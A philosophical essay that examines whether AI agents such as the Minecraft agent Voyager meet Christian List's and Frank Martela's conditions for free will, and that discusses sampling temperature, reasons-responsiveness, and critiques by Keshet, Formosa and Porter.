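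Now suppose that Voyager's reasons do settle its choice, so that all four states lead to fishing. List says that a predictable choice can still be free. He dislikes alcohol and always orders a soft drink at restaurants. His friends can predict this, but he says he still has the capacity to choose otherwise. This is plausible. But if every state of his brain that fits his preferences leads to a soft drink, only one outcome is possible at the level of the agent too. When List says he has alternatives, he must mean something looser, such as that wine is on the menu and he would get it if he asked. The kleptomaniac also has alternatives in this sense, since she would leave the necklace if she chose to.

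### Applying the test to Voyager

Voyager's designers gave it one standing instruction, to discover as many different things as possible. GPT-4 receives a description of the character's inventory and surroundings, proposes a task and writes a short program to carry it out. If the program fails, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again. Voyager stores programs that work in a library of skills and can use them later for harder tasks. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes the language model in such agents as both planner and executor, because it divides a large goal into smaller ones, evaluates how it has done and revises its plan.

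Martela's paper, *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that "the best (and only viable) way" to explain Voyager's behavior is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions (abstract in Neuroscience News, *Does AI Have Free Will?*).

Suppose Voyager has a wooden pickaxe and some stone, and proposes to make a stone pickaxe. The natural explanation of the program it then writes is that it wants a better pickaxe and believes it has the stone to make one. Critics of language models call them "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only produce words that are statistically likely to follow other words, and have no beliefs. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann's answer that having beliefs may be a good way to predict words, just as an accurate picture of the world helps people invest money or plan a journey. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language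 models represent where cities are and when events happened, and that these representations were robust to changes in the wording of the prompt. This shows that researchers can look for something like beliefs inside a model, though it doesn't show that Voyager has beliefs about its stone.

Voyager also has alternatives in List's sense. It could have built a shelter or looked for coal, and we explain why it didn't by saying that a better pickaxe would let it discover more.

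Control is easy to check in Voyager because its current task is written in plain English. Voyager would write a different program if someone replaced "make a stone pickaxe" with "catch a fish", but it would still make the pickaxe if someone only moved the character a few steps to the left. List's intention to vote had to meet the same two conditions.

So Voyager plausibly passes, but the kleptomaniac seems to meet the third condition too. She wouldn't take the necklace if she didn't intend to, and with that intention she would also take it from a different shelf. List says that people who act from compulsion fail his test, so presumably he thinks they have no alternatives. Voyager can decide what to discover next, but it resembles her in that nothing it learns in the game can lead it to give up discovering things.

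Voyager is already old by AI standards. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that GPT-4 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, over 250 times as long. An agent that works around unexpected obstacles in tasks that long is harder to explain without mentioning its goals, which supports the case that it meets List's first condition. But duration alone is weak evidence, since a backup program can also copy files for 16 hours, and an agent can pursue an aim for days without being able to question it.

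### Martela's assassin drone

Martela's other example is the Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone with the cognitive abilities of present-day drones. He thinks it meets the same three conditions as Voyager. According to Neuroscience News, he also thinks his conclusion applies broadly to today's language-model agents.

Martela calls what they have "functional free will". An entity has it if observers need to assume free will to understand and predict what it does. He says this doesn't mean the entity is conscious. Nor does it have what he calls physical free will, which would mean its intentions altered the chain of physical causes.

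Suppose someone orders a Spitenik to kill a journalist. It finds that she has left home, searches two places she often visits, and sees her collecting her son from school. Whether it strikes now or waits for a clear shot, we will explain its choice by its goal and what it believes about her movements. The example fits all three of List's conditions. But a person in the drone's place could also have refused to kill her, or waited because of the children. The test doesn't require the drone to be able to treat her life or the children's presence as a reason not to strike.

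List thinks free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because a responsible agent also needs the capacity for moral thought. In his view, many animals may have free will without being moral agents. Martela also says that free will isn't enough for responsibility, but he warns that responsibility may move from developers to AI agents. That warning needs more support because, as Hellström says, responsibility isn't a fixed quantity.

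### Why random sampling is not free will

Language models can give different answers to the same question, and people sometimes suggest that this is a kind of freedom. The variation usually comes from sampling. The model gives each possible next word a score, and the computer picks a word at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where exp is the exponential function. T is a setting called the temperature, which controls how much the scores matter.

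Suppose for simplicity that there are only two options, fishing with a score of 2 and hunting with a score of 1. The probability of fishing is then:

- at T = 1, exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 73%
- at T = 0.5, exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(2)) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.39) = 88%

An engineer who lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes fishing more likely, but she doesn't give the model more control over whether it fishes, because its scores for the options stay the same. Raising the temperature makes the choice more random, but it doesn't make the model freer. At very high temperatures the probabilities approach 50% each, whatever the scores are, so the model's assessment of the options hardly affects what it does.

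In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) also argues that sampling adds "indeterminacy, not authorship". He thinks free will consists in responding to reasons and owning one's actions, and doesn't depend on indeterminism. He concludes that language models don't have free will.

He is right about sampling, but that doesn't show that the model makes no choices. Suppose a woman rejects eight restaurants because they are too expensive, then tosses a coin to decide between the other two. She still made a choice when she rejected the eight. If a language model chooses anything, it must do so in the computation that produces the scores. Fishing might score 2 because the character has a rod and the pig is on the far side of the river, and those are reasons to fish.

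So Keshet also has to argue that the computation involves no real reasons. He compares the model with a thermometer that reads 22°C. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake, because the number means something only to the people who read it. He contrasts this with someone who makes a promise, understands it as her own commitment and can later recognise that she has broken it. He doesn't think models that write out their reasoning are any different from other models, because they select between possible answers by likelihood or an external score, without recognising that one answer is supported by better reasons.

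Voyager compares the result with the task it set itself and tries again if it has failed. This looks a little like recognising that one hasn't done what one meant to do. Keshet could say that "failed" means something only to us, but that reply would rely on Searle's Chinese room argument, which he cites, and it won't persuade anyone who rejects that argument.

Part of his argument rests on an incomplete account of how models learn. He says that they learn to predict the next word in human texts, and that sampling plays no part in training. But developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own attempts at a task and learns from the results. This doesn't give the model commitments, but it weakens the claim that the model learns only regularities in language.

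### Whether the test is too easy to pass

We could also say that McCarthy's thermostat, which supposedly believes that the room is too cold, chooses to turn on the heating, but nobody thinks that it has free will. List replies that we should attribute free will to a system only if treating it as an agent explains its behaviour better than any alternative. We can explain a thermostat perfectly well, and more simply, as a switch that responds to temperature.

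*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) treats agency as a matter of degree and excludes thermostats because they can't adapt when the effects of their actions change. If somebody replaced the heater with an air conditioner, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room got cold. Voyager would do better in a similar situation, since it can rewrite a program that has the wrong effect.

A chess program is a harder case. It considers the legal moves and picks the one that scores highest by a formula that encodes its goals. List says we could equally describe it as a device with a fixed rule that maps each position to exactly one next position. This is true, but the rule would be useless to someone who wanted to know why the program gave up its knight. A useful answer would be that it was trying to trap the queen. List concedes in a footnote that we may not be able to state the rule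 without mentioning the formula, in which case the description still includes the goals.

List has also loosened his test. In the first draft, from late 2024, he said that a system has free will only if it is "explanatorily indispensable" to treat it as an agent that chooses. By March 2025 he required only good explanatory reasons for doing so, and he kept this wording in the abstract of the final version that August. Neither version gives quite the result he wants. The chess program fails the stricter test, but Voyager may fail it as well, because a programmer can describe what Voyager does as a series of prompts, programs and error messages. Under the looser test, the explanation only has to be better than the alternatives, so Voyager passes, but a strong chess program probably does too.

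Martela's claim that there is no other viable way to explain Voyager would meet even the stricter standard, but it seems too strong. Suppose Voyager keeps trying to make a bed after running out of wool. This is more likely because the description it receives left out the wool than because it is stubborn, and a programmer would find the omission by reading the prompts. So talking about Voyager's goals isn't the only way to understand it. Voyager could still be an agent, since we sometimes explain people without appealing to their goals too, for instance when an illness makes someone forgetful.

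List could accept that a chess program has free will, but only over its moves. He already accepts that companies can have free will, because economists successfully explain them as agents that choose between options to make a profit. This is consistent, but then having free will in his sense is little evidence that something could deserve blame.

### Whether talk of goals is only a useful description

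Another objection is that Voyager is really only a mechanism, though it may be convenient to talk as if it had goals. List answers that a correct description at one level doesn't make a description at another level false. A computer is a physical system in which electricity flows through chips, but it also runs applications, and software engineers couldn't do their work without talking about them. Similarly, a person can be both a physical system and someone who keeps promises.

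This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Voyager can't have goals because it consists of calculations. But it doesn't show that Voyager has goals, since some useful descriptions are false. For example, sailors can navigate well by assuming that the stars move around the earth.

A related worry is that the usefulness of mentioning intentions depends on what we know. List says that a system qualifies if it is so complex that we can't feasibly explain it without mentioning intentions. Suppose engineers find a simple way next year to explain everything Voyager does from its circuits. It would be strange if Voyager then lost its free will, since nothing about it would have changed.

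List anticipates this worry by comparing a good explanation with a driving licence. A licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it doesn't make them able to. Similarly, the success of an explanation may be evidence that the system is an agent. The engineers' discovery would then show that Voyager probably never had free will, rather than that it had lost it. This avoids the strange result, but passing the test is then only evidence, which further facts about the system can outweigh.

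*Interrogating artificial agency* argues that to decide whether a system is an agent, we have to look at its architecture as well as its behaviour. Suppose a program replays a recording of everything Voyager did in one game. If nothing in the game world changed, the two would behave identically, and "it wants a pickaxe" would predict what both of them do. But if an obstacle appeared, Voyager could respond to it, while the replay would
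repeat the recorded actions even if they no longer worked.

A system's architecture can also give reason to doubt that it is an agent. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) argues that there is a case for regarding generative agents as genuine agents within the closed, simulated world they inhabit. These are characters that remember what has happened to them and make plans. But they sometimes retrieve the wrong memory or invent events that never happened. Minecraft is also a closed world, so even if Voyager is an agent there, the same design might not be one in a hospital.

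### What incompatibilists mean by free will

Incompatibilists can accept everything List says about Voyager and still deny that it has free will. They ask whether Voyager could have hunted the pig given the complete state of the computer. In state C it couldn't have, and describing the computer in less detail doesn't make another outcome possible.

List replies that free will in this sense is of little practical interest, and he points out that almost 60% of philosophers in a recent survey called themselves compatibilists. A sizeable minority did not, and the number of supporters doesn't settle the matter. List's better argument is that courts would still have to distinguish a planned crime from sleepwalking even if human brains were deterministic too.

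Martela concedes more to incompatibilists, since he doesn't claim that Voyager's intentions alter physical causes. He claims only that we can't understand Voyager without assuming functional free will. A libertarian could agree and still say that functional free will isn't the kind of free will she was asking about.

She can also consistently say that people have free will and Voyager doesn't. We know how the computer's program works, but nobody has shown that the human brain is deterministic. A device that used radioactive decay to pick Voyager's words would not change her mind, because it would not give Voyager any more control.

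*Free will as structured unpredictability* tries to describe what else is needed, defining free will as a capacity for choice "beyond deterministic prediction" that is not random and remains meaningful in ethical, cultural or creative terms. This rules out the radioactive device. But it also seems to rule out List's choice of soft drink if his friends can predict it with certainty, even though few people would say that he orders it unfreely.

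### A bacterium and a program

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, think that present AI systems lack even basic agency. Their example of a basic agent is a bacterium, which moves towards food and away from danger and constantly adjusts its behaviour to stay alive. They argue that an AI system only appears to have goals of its own, because it pursues objectives that people set in advance. They also say that systems such as ChatGPT only react to prompts and can't learn from experience as it happens.

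The last point doesn't fit Voyager very well. The language model inside it doesn't change while it plays, but Voyager as a whole improves by storing the programs that worked. In response to the point about prompts, List also suggests that an agent that acts only after a prompt may be like a hibernating animal, whose agency is inactive for part of the year. He adds that a drone could guard a coastline for months after a single instruction and respond to threats that nobody had specified in advance.

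People gave Voyager its main objective, but the bacterium didn't choose its objective either, since that came from natural selection. Anyone who objects that Voyager's objective came from people has to explain why the origin of an aim matters. The same goes for the broader objection that a designed machine can't be the source of its actions.

A more convincing difference is that the bacterium has something at stake. It dies if it stops finding food, whereas Voyager's character comes back to life after dying and the program carries on. This may be why it seems natural to say the bacterium acts for its own sake. But it isn't clear that free will requires an interest in one's own survival. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* begins with Noor Inayat Khan, a British wireless operator in occupied Paris. She was her network's last radio link in 1943, so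 she refused an offer of rescue, and she was later shot at Dachau. Her refusal was a clear case of free choice, and she made it at the risk of her life.

The same paper says that she acted from values she treated as her own. Formosa and colleagues require something similar for full autonomy, which they distinguish from basic agency. An autonomous agent can set its own goals, and can reflect on its values and change them. It also has a decent range of worthwhile options. To show what lacking such options means, they use the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man in a pit who can only decide whether to drink his drop of water now or later. They think current AI systems meet none of these conditions, and compare them with people who grew up under severe oppression, because the systems' values were imposed by others and the systems have no way to criticise those values.

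This objection applies to Voyager. GPT-4 could write a paragraph arguing that discovering things is pointless, but nothing in Voyager's design would let that paragraph change the standing instruction.

List could reply that Formosa and colleagues are asking for more than free will, since most people who order a soft drink do so freely without first examining their values. This is fair, but unlike Voyager, those people could examine their values if they had a reason to. Formosa and colleagues don't rule out that a future system without consciousness could be a moral agent to a limited extent, if it could recognise and weigh moral considerations in a wide range of new situations. In *Transforming Agency* (2024, revised March 2026), Barandiaran and Almendros also deny that language models are autonomous agents and think that broad definitions of agency include too much.

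### Porter's moral dilemmas

Voyager's tasks involve few if any moral reasons, but Porter (2024) gave language models moral dilemmas in *Moral Agency in Silico*. Like List, Porter follows Dennett and looks for free will in what a system can do. A model must weigh different outcomes, keep its decisions consistent with its values, and adjust them when it gets new information. It must also notice when it has contradicted itself, feel discomfort about the contradiction, and try to correct it.

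Porter set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the option with the highest score and in principle gives the same answer to the same prompt. Porter then changed the dilemmas, for instance by involving someone the model was supposed to have a personal relationship with, or by having other people put pressure on it. Porter also prompted the models to review their earlier decisions. The hypothesis would have been false if the answers had stayed the same throughout. Porter reports that the models deliberated and adjusted their choices in response to new information and to inconsistencies in what they had said.

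With sampling switched off, chance can't easily explain why an answer changed, so the change in the prompt must have made the difference. But Porter's hypothesis is still too easy to confirm, because almost any program that reads the prompt would give different answers to different prompts, including one that agreed with whoever wrote last.

An agent could also fail Porter's standard for the wrong reason. A woman who refuses to lie about a colleague, even when her whole department presses her to, may be responding to reasons better than anyone else there. If she refused in every version of the dilemma, the standard would count this as evidence against her free will.

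The requirement about discomfort raises a different problem, because discomfort is ordinarily a conscious feeling and Porter describes language models as lacking consciousness. The study could show that a model writes about being uncomfortable or corrects a contradiction, but a model could do either without feeling uncomfortable.

A better experiment would test whether the model can tell good reasons from mere pressure. Suppose a model advises a nurse to tell a patient the truth about his illness. In one version, the patient has said clearly that he doesn't want to know. In another, the nurse's manager keeps telling her to stay quiet but gives no reason. A model that responds to reasons should at least reconsider its advice in the first version and keep it in the second. The researchers could then change the wording, the patient and the illness to see whether the pattern holds. If it did,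 this would be good evidence that the model's advice is reasons-responsive, though it would not persuade an incompatibilist or show that the model cared about the patient.
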